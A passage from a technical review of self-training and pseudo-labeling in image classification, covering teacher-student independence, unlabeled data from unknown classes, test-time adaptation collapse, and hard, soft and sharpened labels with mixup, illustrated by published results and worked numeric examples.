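| Ordinary pseudo-labeling | 59.7% | 54.1% |
| Mean Teacher | 58.6% | 56.4% |
| FixMatch | 59.3% | 55.6% |
| FlexMatch | 65.4% | 64.4% |
| Debiased Self-Training | 71.1% | 68.7% |

In this test, using a separate labeling model helped only when that model was more than an averaged copy of the learning model. Mean Teacher did no better than ordinary pseudo-labeling on the backbone pretrained with labels, and only slightly better on the other backbone. FlexMatch, which has no separate teacher but adjusts its thresholds for each class, beat both methods. These backbones date from 2022 or earlier, and four labels per class is an extreme case, so the gains may differ for newer models or larger labeled sets.

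Pretraining also makes some failures harder to undo. When a network was trained with FixMatch from random weights, its accuracy sometimes fell sharply and then recovered. With a pretrained network, accuracy dropped less often but did not recover, partly because training on wrong labels had erased useful pretrained features.

Repeating the teacher–student cycle didn't compensate for a weak starting teacher. Chen, Jiang and colleagues ran Noisy Student on CIFAR-100 for three rounds after the initial training on human labels. With 400 labels and a backbone pretrained with labels, it reached 52.8% accuracy, about the same as FixMatch and 4.6 points above training on the human labels alone. Adding the separate heads and the worst-case head raised it to 68.9%. The researchers reported only the final round, so it's unclear when the gains stopped, but three rounds with a fixed teacher produced less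 than a quarter of the improvement achieved with the added heads. The parsers that labeled data for each other in 2003 provide clearer evidence of a plateau.

### How independent are the two parts?

A second model can expose only the mistakes that it doesn't share. In the earlier example, a model accepted 6,000 pseudo-labels and 300 were wrong. If a second model has a 5% error rate and its errors are independent of the first model's, it gets only about 15 of those 300 images wrong and contradicts the other 285 labels. If it has the same error rate but repeats 80% of the first model's mistakes, it contradicts only 60.

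The methods share different things with the learning network:

| Method | What produces the pseudo-labels | What it has in common with the learner |
|---|---|---|
| Mean Teacher | An average of the learner's past weights | Everything except the latest updates |
| Deep Co-Training, *Dual Student* | A second network with a different random start | The images, usually the architecture, and labels received from the learner |
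| Cross pseudo supervision | A second network | The same, plus the pretrained backbone weights at the start |
| Meta Pseudo Labels | A second network, updated by the learner's results | The images and human labels |
| Debiased Self-Training | A head trained only on human labels | The whole backbone |

Sharing more weights between the labeling and learning models doesn't necessarily make a method perform worse. Debiased Self-Training shares nearly all of its weights between the two and still beat methods with a separate teacher, because its labeling head doesn't train on pseudo-labels. The parser reranker didn't train on them either. Networks that label for each other start out more independent, but they lose some of that independence with every label they exchange, so Deep Co-Training needs a loss term that keeps them different.

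The measurements of independence are also indirect. Ke and colleagues measured the distance between two networks' predictions, and Qiao and colleagues measured whether both networks misclassify the same altered image. Neither group counted how often the two networks make the same mistake on ordinary images, which is what matters for confirmation bias.

Two networks that share labeled images and a pretrained backbone are likely to be weak on the same classes, and so to make many of the same mistakes. In the experiments with four labels per class, the classes a network did badly on depended on which images people had happened to label and, even when those images stayed the same, on the pretrained weights. Giving each network a different random head would do little to make their weaknesses differ. Starting them from different pretrained models would probably help more, but they would still learn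 from the same few human labels.

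## Unlabeled data that does not match the task, 2018 onward

In most of the image experiments described so far, researchers took a fully labeled dataset such as CIFAR-10 and hid most of the labels, so every unlabeled image belonged to a class the network was learning. Unlabeled images from the web or a camera may not belong to any of those classes. Someone building a classifier for ten people's faces might add a large collection of photographs of strangers, and almost none of them would show any of the ten. Oliver and colleagues gave this example in 2018 and tested how such data affects a classifier.

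### Six animals and four vehicles

Before testing mismatched data, Oliver and colleagues checked how much unlabeled data helps when it does match. An earlier paper had reported that the Π model cut the error on CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels from 34.9% to 12.4%. Oliver and colleagues suspected that such gains owed a lot to badly tuned baselines, so they used the same network throughout and gave the baseline and every method 1,000 tuning trials each. In this comparison, the Π model cut the error only from 20.3% to 16.4%. Pseudo-labeling reached 17.8%, and the best method, which combined entropy minimization with a form of consistency regularization, reached 13.1%.

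"Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms" (2018) tested the effect of mismatch by training a classifier on CIFAR-10's six animal classes, with 400 human labels each. The unlabeled images came from four classes, and the researchers varied how many of those were animals. At 50% mismatch, two were animals and two were vehicles, which the classifier had no class for. All of the semi-supervised methods became less accurate as the mismatch grew, and some were less accurate than the same network trained on the 2,400 human labels alone. The researchers did not retune the methods for each level of mismatch, and they thought that doing so might narrow the gap.

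Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Deep Semi-Supervised Learning for Unseen-Class Unlabeled Data*, ran a similar experiment with a larger network and 20,000 unlabeled images. Many of the methods performed worse than the baseline when 40% of the unlabeled images came from unknown classes.

Someone with few labels may not notice the damage. Oliver and colleagues estimated that measuring a classifier's error to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence, takes nearly 20,000 labeled validation images. That estimate may be too pessimistic, but in practice they could not tell the methods apart on a validation set a tenth the size of the training set.

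### Why a truck becomes a confident horse

A classifier's probabilities add up to 1 over its classes, so a six-animal classifier has to divide all of its probability among animals even when the image shows a truck. Those probabilities depend only on the differences between the raw scores. If "horse" scores 8 and the other five animals score 3, the probability of "horse" is 0.97. It is also 0.97 if "horse" scores 1 and the others score −4, so a confidence threshold of 0.95 accepts both predictions, even though the scores in the second case show little evidence for any animal.

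Mislabeling the truck is worse than mislabeling the cat in the earlier example because no pseudo-label for the truck can be right. Correctly labeled cats nearby might eventually pull the cat back to the right class, but the truck's neighbors are other trucks, which all have wrong labels too.

Suppose that 6,000 of 10,000 unlabeled images show known classes and 4,000 do not. The model accepts 3,600 of the known images, with 95% of the labels correct, and 1,200 of the unknown ones. All 1,200 of those labels are wrong, because the model can only assign known classes. Together with the 180 errors on known images, they make 29% of the pseudo-labels wrong. Accepted predictions would still be 95% accurate on a human-labeled validation set, because it contains only known classes. Recalibrating on that set would therefore miss most of the errors.

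Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Semi-Supervised Learning with Out of Distribution Data*, found that unknown images close to the boundary between known classes harm performance more than distant ones. They also found that unknown images can degrade performance, regardless of their assigned labels, through batch normalization, which many networks use to rescale features by the average and spread of the current batch.

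### A controlled test

The earlier experiments kept the amount of unlabeled data fixed, so each vehicle replaced an animal, and accuracy might have dropped only because fewer useful images remained. In *Re-Evaluating the Impact of Unseen-Class Unlabeled Data on Semi-Supervised Learning Model*, He, Dong and colleagues (2025) kept all the known-class images and added unknown-class ones. The table shows test accuracy for some of the methods they tested on CIFAR-10 with 100 human labels.

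| Method | No unknown images | All unknown images added |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | 61.7% | 61.7% |
| Pseudo-labeling | 67.7% | 65.4% |
| Π model | 66.7% | 63.0% |
| FixMatch | 61.2% | 36.5% |
| FlexMatch | 77.0% | 63.8% |
| UASD | 61.8% | 61.8% |

He and colleagues conclude that unknown classes do not necessarily harm a model and sometimes help, but their results support the first claim only weakly. Of the 15 methods in this test, 13 lost accuracy, and six finished below the model trained on human labels alone. The two that held steady, including UASD, which averages many past predictions to make its targets, had gained almost nothing from the matching images. On CIFAR-100, one method's accuracy rose from 38.0% to 39.6% as images from unknown classes were added, but training on human labels alone gave 42.2%.

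The experiment shows that the size of the harm depends heavily on the method. Ordinary pseudo-labeling lost about two points and FixMatch lost 25, so one method's result is little help in predicting another's.

### Unknown classes, changed appearance, changed proportions

Unlabeled data can also differ from labeled data when both contain the same classes. For example, a detector trained on street scenes in clear weather may have to work in fog. Every object in the fog still belongs to a known class, so self-training can succeed. The model may label lightly fogged images correctly, and training on those labels then helps it with denser fog. Self-training on British text worked in roughly this way for the parsers described earlier. However, the first labels may be less accurate than the model's performance on clear images suggests. If the model initially labels most foggy cyclists "pedestrian",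 self-training spreads that mistake.

Class proportions can change even if each image looks familiar. Suppose a model trained on equal numbers of cats and dogs classifies 90% of each correctly, and then labels 900 dogs and 100 cats. It labels 90 of the dogs "cat", along with 90 of the cats, so half of the "cat" pseudo-labels are wrong even though 90% of all the labels are right. The next model learns a "cat" class that is half dogs. A penalty that pushes predictions toward an even spread, which is a common defense against collapse, makes this worse, because labeling 500 of these images "cat" means getting at least 400 wrong. (Labeled and unlabeled data can also share the same skewed proportions, which is a separate problem.)

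Matching the overall statistics of two datasets does not resolve all these cases. *Generalization Under Scrutiny*, a 2026 survey of object detection, warns that aligning the features of labeled and unlabeled images without regard to category can reduce accuracy when the two sets contain different classes. Such alignment might make the features of trucks more like those of horses, which would make the two harder to distinguish.

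### Weighting images by their effect on the labeled loss

*Rethinking Safe Semi-supervised Learning* (2023) calls a method safe if adding unlabeled data leaves a model no worse than ordinary supervised training. The safe method that Guo and colleagues proposed, DS3L, gives each unlabeled image a weight, which a small function computes from the image. Each training step has three parts:

1. The model takes a gradient step on the human labels plus the weighted loss on a batch of unlabeled images. In their experiments, the unlabeled loss penalized different predictions for an image and a noisy copy of it.
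2. The updated model's loss on the human-labeled images shows how well it now fits them.
3. The weighting function takes a gradient step of its own, in the direction that would have made the labeled loss lower.

DS3L decides how much each unlabeled image counts by checking whether a training step on the unlabeled images also lowers the loss on the human-labeled ones. Meta Pseudo Labels uses the same signal to change the pseudo-labels. Training with DS3L takes about three times as long as usual.

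Guo and colleagues tested DS3L on six of the ten MNIST digits, with 10 labels each, and on the six CIFAR-10 animals. On both datasets it stayed above the baseline when more than 60% of the unlabeled images came from unknown classes. Its weights also separated known from unknown images better than confidence did. At 60% mismatch on CIFAR-10, a random unknown image ranked above a random known one 15.0% of the time by confidence and 10.5% of the time by weight.

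A theorem guarantees that DS3L is never worse than learning from the labeled data alone, but only as measured by loss on the labeled training examples. The supervised model in this comparison has, by definition, the lowest possible loss on those examples, so the theorem guarantees only that DS3L will fit them equally well. A second result covers new images, but it bounds how close the learned weights come to the best possible weights and does not compare DS3L with supervised training.

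DS3L assumes that the human labels are a reliable sample of the task, since it uses only those labels to determine which unlabeled images help. It also trains on the same labels. Once the network fits them almost perfectly, the gradient of the labeled loss is close to zero and probably provides little further guidance for weighting the unlabeled images.

The strength of the baseline matters here too. Saito, Kim and Saenko (2021) left DS3L out of the comparison in *OpenMatch* because its reported error on CIFAR-10 with 400 labels per class was above 20%, while their own network had 20.0% error when trained on the human labels alone.

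### Rejecting unknown classes

*OpenMatch* tries to identify the unknown images and keep them out of pseudo-labeling. Alongside the usual classifier, the network has a small detector for each class, which estimates the probability that an image belongs to that class rather than any other. These probabilities don't have to sum to one across classes, so a truck can get a low probability from every detector, including those for "horse" and "cat".

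For an image that people labeled "horse", the loss trains the "horse" detector to accept the image. It also trains one other detector, the one closest to accepting the image, to reject it. On unlabeled images, one loss term pushes each detector toward a definite answer, and another penalizes different answers for two random crops of the same image. The second term compares probabilities rather than hard labels, since a hard label for an unknown image might be wrong. After ten epochs, the network starts selecting unlabeled images for FixMatch. It predicts a class for each image and selects the image only if that class's detector gives a probability of at least 0.5.

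The table shows the test error on known classes.

| Dataset | Known / unknown classes | Human labels only | FixMatch | OpenMatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 100 labels per class | 6 / 4 | 30.5% | 29.8% | 7.1% |
| CIFAR-100, 100 labels per class | 80 / 20 | 34.7% | 34.1% | 29.5% |
| ImageNet-30, 10% labeled | 20 / 10 | 20.9% | 12.9% | 10.4% |

FixMatch gained almost nothing from the unlabeled images on the first two datasets. Saito and colleagues measured how often the outlier score ranks a random unknown test image as more of an outlier than a random known one, where guessing would give 50%. On CIFAR-10, the network trained on human labels alone scored 64.7%, FixMatch scored 60.4%, and OpenMatch scored 99.7%. FixMatch had trained on trucks labeled as animals, which made trucks harder to recognize as outliers. This is confirmation bias across a whole group of images. On ImageNet-30,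 a 30-class subset of ImageNet, the unknown classes were already easier to distinguish from the known ones, and FixMatch helped without any outlier detector.

OpenMatch assumes that unknown classes look different from known ones, and Saito and colleagues acknowledge that it has difficulty when the two look similar. Telling animals from vehicles is a fairly easy case. The detectors also need enough human labels to learn the limits of each class. In a controlled test by He and colleagues with only 100 labels, OpenMatch's accuracy fell from 71.3% to 47.3% as unknown images arrived. Training on the human labels alone gave 61.7%.

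### A model that keeps adapting to a changing stream

Mismatch is hardest to control in test-time adaptation, where usually no human labels keep the model from drifting and the data can change repeatedly, as when fog turns to rain. Tent, a common method, minimizes the entropy of the model's predictions on every incoming image.

Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023), in *RDumb*, suspected that existing tests were too short to show the consequences. The usual test at ImageNet scale is a stream of 750,000 images with 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise and blur. Press and colleagues built streams of 7.5 million images in which one corruption gradually replaces another. They chose the severities to keep an unadapted network's accuracy constant, so any decline comes from the adaptation. They call a model collapsed when it becomes less accurate than the same model without adaptation. This standard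 is looser than that of Hoang and colleagues, who required the model to stop predicting some class altogether.

The table shows average accuracy for a 50-layer network on the short stream and on the long stream of medium difficulty.

| Method | 750,000 images | 7.5 million images |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 18.0% | 17.3% |
| Tent | 15.6% | 1.4% |
| CoTTA | 34.0% | 7.7% |
| ETA | 43.8% | 1.1% |
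| EATA | 41.8% | 35.4% |
| RDumb | 46.5% | 38.9% |

CoTTA and ETA appear to be large improvements on the short stream but collapse on the long one. CoTTA collapses despite two defenses, a moving-average teacher and a rule that restores 0.1% of the weights to their original values at every step. ETA skips uncertain images and images that resemble earlier ones. EATA adds a penalty for moving the weights away from their starting point, and this prevented collapse here.

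RDumb is ETA with all weights reset every 1,000 steps, or 64,000 images. Resetting works because ETA adapts faster than it degrades. On corruptions set aside for tuning, ETA's accuracy peaked after about 12,500 images and then declined more slowly than it had risen, so the model quickly regains most of the accuracy it loses in a reset. The exact interval matters little within a broad range. Tuning accuracy was 46.0% with resets every 500 steps, 46.7% with 1,000 and 46.4% with 2,000, but it fell to 42.1% with 125.

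The researchers also found that the network's weights grow during entropy minimization, but the sharp growth came only after accuracy had already collapsed, too late to serve as an early warning.

Resetting discards everything the model has learned, including what was correct. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) reports that accuracy drops sharply immediately after every reset and argues that one fixed interval is unlikely to suit every stream. It also finds the long-run problem in newer methods that use averaged teachers, both on corrupted photographs and on images that differ in artistic style. The selective resets Lim and colleagues proposed in 2026 partly address these problems with resetting, since they depend on the model's predictions and leave some layers unchanged.

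### Objects that never get a label

Fog and rain cause an additional problem for object detectors. Many detectors first propose regions of the image that might contain an object, then classify each region and adjust its outline. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* stresses that later stages cannot recover an object that the first stage missed. If a detector proposes regions for only 70% of the pedestrians in fog, it can find at most 70% of them, however well its classifier adapts.

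Missed objects limit self-training in object detection in a way that has no counterpart in classification. If the teacher misses a pedestrian, there is no pseudo-label for a confidence threshold to filter out, and a student that treats the teacher's detections as complete will learn that this part of the image is background. A stricter threshold can make the problem worse because it removes more real objects along with the false ones.

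The survey also distinguishes changes in context from changes in appearance. A car may look the same in two cities but appear at a different size or in denser traffic, which affects both the proposals and the classification. These changes can reinforce one another, and incomplete or inconsistent human labels carry over into the pseudo-labels. The survey does not measure how much each cause contributes.

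### Do pretrained models reduce the harm?

A pretrained model can sometimes make the mismatched data unnecessary. Oliver and colleagues trained their network on small ImageNet images and then on the 4,000 CIFAR-10 labels, with no unlabeled data. Its error was 12.1%, lower than that of any method that used unlabeled images. After they removed the 252 ImageNet classes that resemble CIFAR-10 classes, the error was 12.9%, still slightly lower than that of those methods. The same approach gave no convincing results on photographed house numbers, which look little like ImageNet images.

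Pretraining may also make unknown images easier to reject. Saito and colleagues note that features learned from ImageNet's 1,000 varied classes separate known from unknown images well without further training, whereas a network that starts from random weights confuses them. They did not test how much this helps self-training.

Starting with a stronger model did not prevent collapse on a changing stream. Press and colleagues tested ViT-B/16, a transformer, on their medium-difficulty stream, where it was 42.0% accurate without adaptation, compared with 17.3% for the 50-layer network. EATA, the only adaptation method in the table that had avoided collapse without full resets, lowered the transformer's accuracy to 38.5%, while RDumb raised it to 50.2%. On the hardest stream, EATA reduced the accuracy of all three transformers they tested. RDumb improved one, left another unchanged and reduced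 the third from 9.3% to 8.0%, so adaptation can reduce accuracy even with regular resets.

These networks date from 2023 or earlier and are small by current standards. The experiments also compare different architectures and do not vary the amount of pretraining within any one of them, so they cannot show how much protection a larger pretrained model would provide.

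## The form of the pseudo-label and the mixup remedy, 2019 onward

Some pseudo-labels will be wrong even when every unlabeled image belongs to a known class. How quickly a network learns a wrong label depends partly on the label's form. A hard pseudo-label puts all the probability on one class, a soft one copies the network's whole predicted distribution, and a sharpened one shifts that distribution toward its most probable class.

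### One wrong prediction in three forms

Suppose a network that classifies images as cats or dogs is given an image of a cat and assigns "dog" a probability of 0.60. For simplicity, the network has a single score, the natural logarithm of the odds of "dog", which starts at ln(0.60/0.40) ≈ 0.41. As in the earlier examples, each training step changes the score by the target minus the predicted probability. The network recomputes its pseudo-label before every step.

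Suppose the model gives "dog" a probability of 0.60. With a hard label, the target is 1, so the first training step adds 0.40 to the score for "dog" and raises its probability to 0.69. With a soft label, the target is 0.60, the same as the prediction, so nothing changes. Sharpening raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is a temperature below 1, and rescales the results to add up to 1. At T = 0.5 it squares them, so 0.60 and 0.40 become 0.36 and 0.16, and the target for "dog" is 0.36/0.52 ≈ 0.69. The first step then adds only 0.09 to the score.

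| Probability of "dog" | Hard label | Soft label | Sharpened label (T = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| After one step | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| After two steps | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| After three steps | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.67 |

The hard label discards the network's uncertainty. A prediction made with 0.60 confidence gets the same target as one made with 0.97, although a calibrated network would be wrong on 40% of the images it predicts at 0.60. Training on these targets helps when the label is correct but otherwise reinforces the network's error.

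The soft label keeps the network's uncertainty but gives it nothing to learn. Of 100 images that a calibrated network rates 60% likely to be dogs, 60 are dogs, so the soft target is already right on average. It can still slow a correction if the network refreshes it only occasionally. If training on nearby cats lowers the probability of "dog" to 0.45 while the stored label is still 0.60, the label pushes the score back up by 0.15 per step, compared with 0.55 for a stored hard label.

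Sharpening falls between soft and hard labels, and its effect depends on confidence. At a prediction of 0.97, the sharpened target is 0.999, almost the same as a hard label. At 0.60, sharpening pushes the prediction upward less than a quarter as strongly as a hard label does. It therefore slows the growth of low-confidence mistakes but offers little protection against confident ones. Even with sharpening, the wrong prediction in the example reaches 0.81 after eight steps.

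### Why soft labels can leave a network unchanged

Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020), in *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, showed that the lack of change in the soft-label column is general. Cross-entropy against a target distribution is lowest when the prediction equals the target, so a model that trains on its own soft labels starts with the lowest possible loss, however much unlabeled data it has, and may never update its weights.

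Hard labels have a related weakness. A linear classifier with no limit on its weights can lower its loss on its own hard labels by multiplying all the weights by a large number, which raises its confidence without changing any predictions. Limiting the weights removes this shortcut, so training has to find a boundary with a wide margin around the points, which may differ from the old boundary.

Kumar and colleagues tested both points on data that change gradually. They trained a network on labeled handwritten digits rotated by at most 5 degrees, then adapted it in stages to unlabeled digits with increasing rotation, up to 60 degrees. At each stage the network labeled the new images, and they dropped the 10% it was least confident about and retrained it on the rest. A second test classified school portraits taken between 1905 and 1973 by the sitter's gender, and a third used synthetic points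 from two moving clusters. The image networks used dropout and batch normalization as regularization. The table shows accuracy at the end of the sequence.

| Pseudo-labels | Synthetic points | Rotating digits | Portraits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft, with regularization | 90.5% | 44.1% | 80.1% |
| Hard, without regularization | 84.6% | 45.8% | 76.5% |
| Hard, with regularization | 99.3% | 83.8% | 82.6% |

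In a companion experiment, a network that never adapted got 31.9% on the rotated digits, so training on soft labels did help, probably in part because dropout kept the student from reproducing its teacher's predictions exactly. The difference between hard and soft labels was very large on the digits but small on the portraits. These tests favor hard labels because the correct classifier keeps changing, and a network that doesn't change with it loses accuracy.

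Tanaka, Ikami and colleagues (2018) got the opposite result in *Joint Optimization Framework for Learning with Noisy Labels*, where the network starts with many wrong labels and has to correct them. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 with corrupted labels, replaced all the labels with the network's own predictions, and kept alternating between training and relabeling. Soft labels recovered more of the true labels than hard ones, and did so sooner. But with soft labels alone, both the weights and the labels got stuck, so the researchers added an entropy penalty like Grandvalet and Bengio's.

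That penalty has nearly the same effect as sharpening. In the cat example, an entropy penalty at full weight would add 0.097 to the score in the first step, and sharpening at T = 0.5 adds 0.092. So the soft labels that did well under label noise were in effect mildly sharpened, and they also raised the scores of wrong predictions.

### Sharpening in MixMatch

Berthelot, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *MixMatch*, built sharpening into a full training method. For each batch of labeled images and an equal number of unlabeled ones, the method works as follows:

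1. Make two randomly flipped and cropped copies of each unlabeled image, and average the network's predictions for them.
2. Sharpen the average at T = 0.5. The result is the pseudo-label for both copies.
3. Put all the labeled and unlabeled images in one pool. Blend each image with a random partner from the pool, and blend their labels in the same proportions. This is mixup.
4. Train on the blends, with cross-entropy for those that are mostly a labeled image and a squared-error loss for those that are mostly an unlabeled one.

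Averaging in the first step can reveal an unstable prediction. If the network gives "dog" 0.90 for one copy and 0.30 for the other, the average is 0.60 and the sharpened label is 0.69, whereas sharpening the first copy's prediction alone would give 0.99.

Berthelot and colleagues chose squared error because it is bounded and therefore less sensitive to wrong labels. In the two-class example, suppose the network gives "dog" a probability of 0.01 and the pseudo-label is a hard "dog". The gradient is 0.99 for cross-entropy but about 0.02 for squared error, so a wrong label has little effect on a network that already confidently predicts the other class. The method multiplies the unlabeled loss by a weight that rises gradually over the first 16,000 steps to a large value (75 on CIFAR-10).

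With 250 labels on CIFAR-10, MixMatch had a test error of 11.1%. In the same code and with the same network, Lee's pseudo-labeling had an error of 50.0%, Mean Teacher 47.3%, and the best earlier method 36.0%. Training on all 50,000 true labels gave 4.2%. Berthelot and colleagues retuned the older methods, which makes the comparison fairer than most. However, they chose settings using 5,000 labeled images, 20 times as many as the network trained on, which someone with only 250 labels could not do.

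They also removed or changed one part of the method at a time. The table shows error on CIFAR-10.

| Version | 250 labels | 4,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 11.8% | 6.0% |
| One altered copy, so no averaging | 17.1% | 8.1% |
| No sharpening | 27.8% | 10.6% |
| No mixup | 39.1% | 11.0% |
| Mixup on labeled images only | 32.2% | 9.2% |
| Mixup on unlabeled images only | 12.4% | 6.8% |
| Labels from a moving-average teacher | 11.9% | 6.5% |

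Removing sharpening more than doubled the error with 250 labels, which is consistent with soft labels giving too little guidance. Removing mixup raised the error even more, and nearly all of mixup's benefit came from applying it to the unlabeled images, whose pseudo-labels could be wrong. Adding the averaged teacher from Mean Teacher did not reduce the error.

### What mixup does to a wrong label

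Mixup trains on δ times one image plus 1 − δ times another, and blends their targets in the same way. The proportion δ is drawn at random from a beta distribution with parameter α. At α = 1, every proportion between 0 and 1 is equally likely, and larger values of α produce more blends near half and half.

Suppose the mislabeled cat has a hard pseudo-label of "dog" and is mixed with a ship at δ = 0.7, so the target is 70% "dog" and 30% "ship". The loss is lowest when the prediction matches this target, where it equals 0.61, the entropy of a 70/30 split. If the network gives "dog" more than 70%, training therefore lowers that probability. The next time the cat comes up, it has a different partner and a different proportion, so the network can't simply memorize one image and its label.

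Mixup weakens a wrong label without removing it. If a cat is mislabeled "dog", its share of the target still goes to "dog" in every blend, and if its partner is also labeled "dog", the target is 100% "dog". When a network has mislabeled a large group of cats in the same way, mixup still trains it to predict mostly "dog" for such images.

*mixup* (2017), which introduced the technique, had already tested it on wrong labels. With a large α, such as 8 or 32, networks trained with mixup had a lower error than those trained with dropout, then the leading defense against wrong labels. They fitted the true labels in the training set better and still resisted fitting the corrupted ones. Combining mixup with dropout worked best. But the researchers had corrupted the labels at random. Kamabattula and colleagues found that a network's own labeling errors follow patterns that make them easier to learn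 than random errors, so the test doesn't show that mixup helps in self-training.

### Soft labels, mixup and a minimum of human labels

Arazo and colleagues tested this directly. They adapted the method of Tanaka and colleagues to self-training, applying the relabeling only to the unlabeled images:

1. Train on the human-labeled images alone for ten epochs.
2. Store the network's predictions for the unlabeled images as soft pseudo-labels.
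3. Train for an epoch on human labels and pseudo-labels together, running each image through the network a second time, unblended, to record a new prediction.
4. At the end of the epoch, replace every pseudo-label with the new prediction, and repeat from step 3 until 400 epochs have passed.

The loss is the cross-entropy on all the labels plus two penalties:

L = cross-entropy + 0.8 R_A + 0.4 R_H

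R_A discourages collapse into one class. It is the sum over classes of p ln(p/h), where h is the network's average probability for a class across the batch and p is the class's share of the data, which Arazo and colleagues took to be equal for all classes. With ten classes, R_A is 0 when the average prediction is even, and 1.85 when it is 91% for one class and 1% for each of the other nine. R_H is the average entropy of the individual predictions, and it discourages flat soft labels, from which the network learns nothing.

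The two penalties need to be balanced. With 500 labels on CIFAR-10, the version with mixup and a minimum number of human labels per batch had a validation error of 13.7% at the chosen weights. When Arazo and colleagues lowered the weight of R_A to 0.1 and raised that of R_H to 2, the error was 84.0%, close to the 90% of a network that gives every image the same class. R_H was pushing each prediction toward certainty, and R_A was too weak to keep the predictions spread over the classes. With R_A back at 0.8 and R_H still at 2, the error was 25.9%.

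When only 500 of tens of thousands of images have human labels, a batch of 100 contains about one of them on average, so the loss consists almost entirely of pseudo-labels. Arazo and colleagues therefore required at least 16 labeled images in every batch. Each labeled image then appears about 17 times during one pass through the unlabeled images. Repeating the labeled images gives the network more frequent updates toward correct labels than giving them a larger weight in the loss would.

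The table shows the validation error for a 13-layer network, with and without each remedy. All four versions use soft labels and both penalties.

| Version | CIFAR-10, 500 labels | CIFAR-10, 4,000 labels | CIFAR-100, 4,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 52.44% | 11.40% | 48.54% |
| At least 16 human labels per batch | 35.08% | 10.90% | 46.60% |
| Mixup | 32.10% | 7.16% | 41.80% |
| Mixup and at least 16 human labels | 13.68% | 6.90% | 38.78% |

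With 500 labels, the naive version probably did worse than no self-training. The same network trained only on the 500 human labels had a test error of 43.6%, though it also used dropout and extra image alterations that the naive version lacked. Soft labels and the two penalties were therefore not enough to prevent confirmation bias.

With 500 labels, mixup alone lowered the error by about 20 points, setting a minimum number of human labels per batch lowered it by 17, and the two together lowered it by 39. Their effects were nearly additive, presumably because mixup limits what the network learns from wrong labels and the minimum gives it more correct ones. The minimum made little difference with 4,000 labels on CIFAR-10, where a batch already contains about nine human labels. Setting it too high increased the error. With 500 labels, the error was 13.1% with a minimum of 8, 14.6% with 32,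 and 19.4% with 64.

#### Measuring certainty in wrong predictions

To check that confirmation bias itself had weakened, Arazo and colleagues measured how certain the network was of its wrong predictions during training. For every misclassified image, they computed the cross-entropy between an even distribution over the classes and the network's prediction, and averaged the results. With ten classes, a prediction that gives every class the same probability scores ln 10 ≈ 2.3. A prediction of 91% for one class and 1% for each of the others scores 4.2, and a prediction of 99.1% for one class and 0.1% for each of the others scores 6.2. If the average rises during training, the network is growing more certain of its mistakes.

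The naive version's certainty in its wrong predictions rose sharply. Mixup lowered it, and with 500 labels the minimum of human labels lowered it slightly more. This measure fits the definition of confirmation bias well, but it leaves out correct predictions. Mixup makes a network less certain in general, so part of the drop may not be specific to mistakes. The drop in error rate is stronger evidence that the remedies worked.

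#### Results and failures

The final version of Arazo and colleagues' method added dropout and random color changes. Its test error on CIFAR-10 was 8.8% with 500 labels and 6.0% with 4,000, compared with 27.5% and 11.4% for Mean Teacher on the same network. On Mini-ImageNet, a set of larger photographs in 100 classes, its error with 10,000 labels was 46.1%, compared with 57.4% for the best earlier method. These figures come from the best epoch of each run, which probably makes them somewhat optimistic. The results were good evidence against the view, generally held at the time, that pseudo-labeling was weaker than consistency regularization.

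The method was much less reliable on other networks. On a 28-layer Wide ResNet with 1.5 million weights, the version with mixup and 16 human labels per batch had a 29.5% error with 500 labels, more than twice that of the 13-layer network. Arazo and colleagues found that this network failed to learn the labeled images properly while it fitted wrong pseudo-labels. A dropout rate of 0.1 lowered the error to 14.1%, and adding color changes lowered it to 10.9%, but a dropout rate of 0.3 gave 30.6%.

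With 250 labels, even the final version failed on two of the three networks. The 13-layer network reached a test error of 9.4%, but an 18-layer residual network did not converge to a reasonable result, averaging 23.9% error, and the Wide ResNet's error was 24.8%. MixMatch had reached 11.1% on the Wide ResNet with the same number of labels. Network size doesn't explain the failures, because the 13-layer network has 3 million weights, more than the Wide ResNet's 1.5 million but fewer than the residual network's 11 million. Someone with 250 labels would have had little way to tell in advance which network would work.

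### Few labels and early mistakes

Errors often rise abruptly as human labels become scarcer. Wen, Pizarro and Williams (2022) studied this in *Training from a Better Start Point*, using FlexMatch on points forming two interlocking crescents. The final pseudo-labels were about equally accurate with 5, 10 or 20 labels per class, but far less accurate with two. The network corrected only a few of its remaining errors after the first 25 of 200 training iterations, so most of the final error was already present by then.

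Wen and colleagues then tested whether it matters when the network gets better labels. They grouped the points into clusters, without using a network, and gave each cluster the class of the labeled points in it. For five epochs they combined these labels with the network's predictions, starting either at the beginning of training or a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through. Over 20 runs, the final network was more accurate the earlier they did this. In the cat example, if the network predicts "dog" with 0.60 and the cluster label is "cat" with 0.70, the average is 0.55 for "cat", so the pseudo-label no longer favors the wrong class.

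The CIFAR-10 experiments used only ten human labels and formed the clusters from features that the network had learned without labels. In some runs, people labeled images chosen for being near the cluster centers. The table shows the mean and standard deviation of accuracy over three runs.

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen images | 58.2% ± 13.0 |
| Randomly chosen images, cluster labels early on | 68.0% ± 16.0 |
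| Images near cluster centers | 76.7% ± 5.3 |
| Images near cluster centers, cluster labels early on | 83.0% ± 5.5 |

With only three runs and such large deviations, the ten-point gain from cluster labels in the random case could be chance. Choosing the images well made a larger and clearer difference. Although the cluster labels from well-chosen images were right only 71% of the time, the final network was 83% accurate, because it kept improving after Wen and colleagues withdrew the labels at 7,000 steps. They did so because the labels raised accuracy early in training but held it back later.

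The method helps less when more labels are available. On ImageNet, it raised accuracy from 30.3% to 37.3% when 0.2% of the images were labeled (two to three per class), and from 57.3% to 58.3% when 1% were labeled. On CIFAR-10 with 40 labels, plain FlexMatch already performed nearly as well as full supervision, and Wen and colleagues considered cluster labels unnecessary there.

### Hard and soft labels in speech and segmentation

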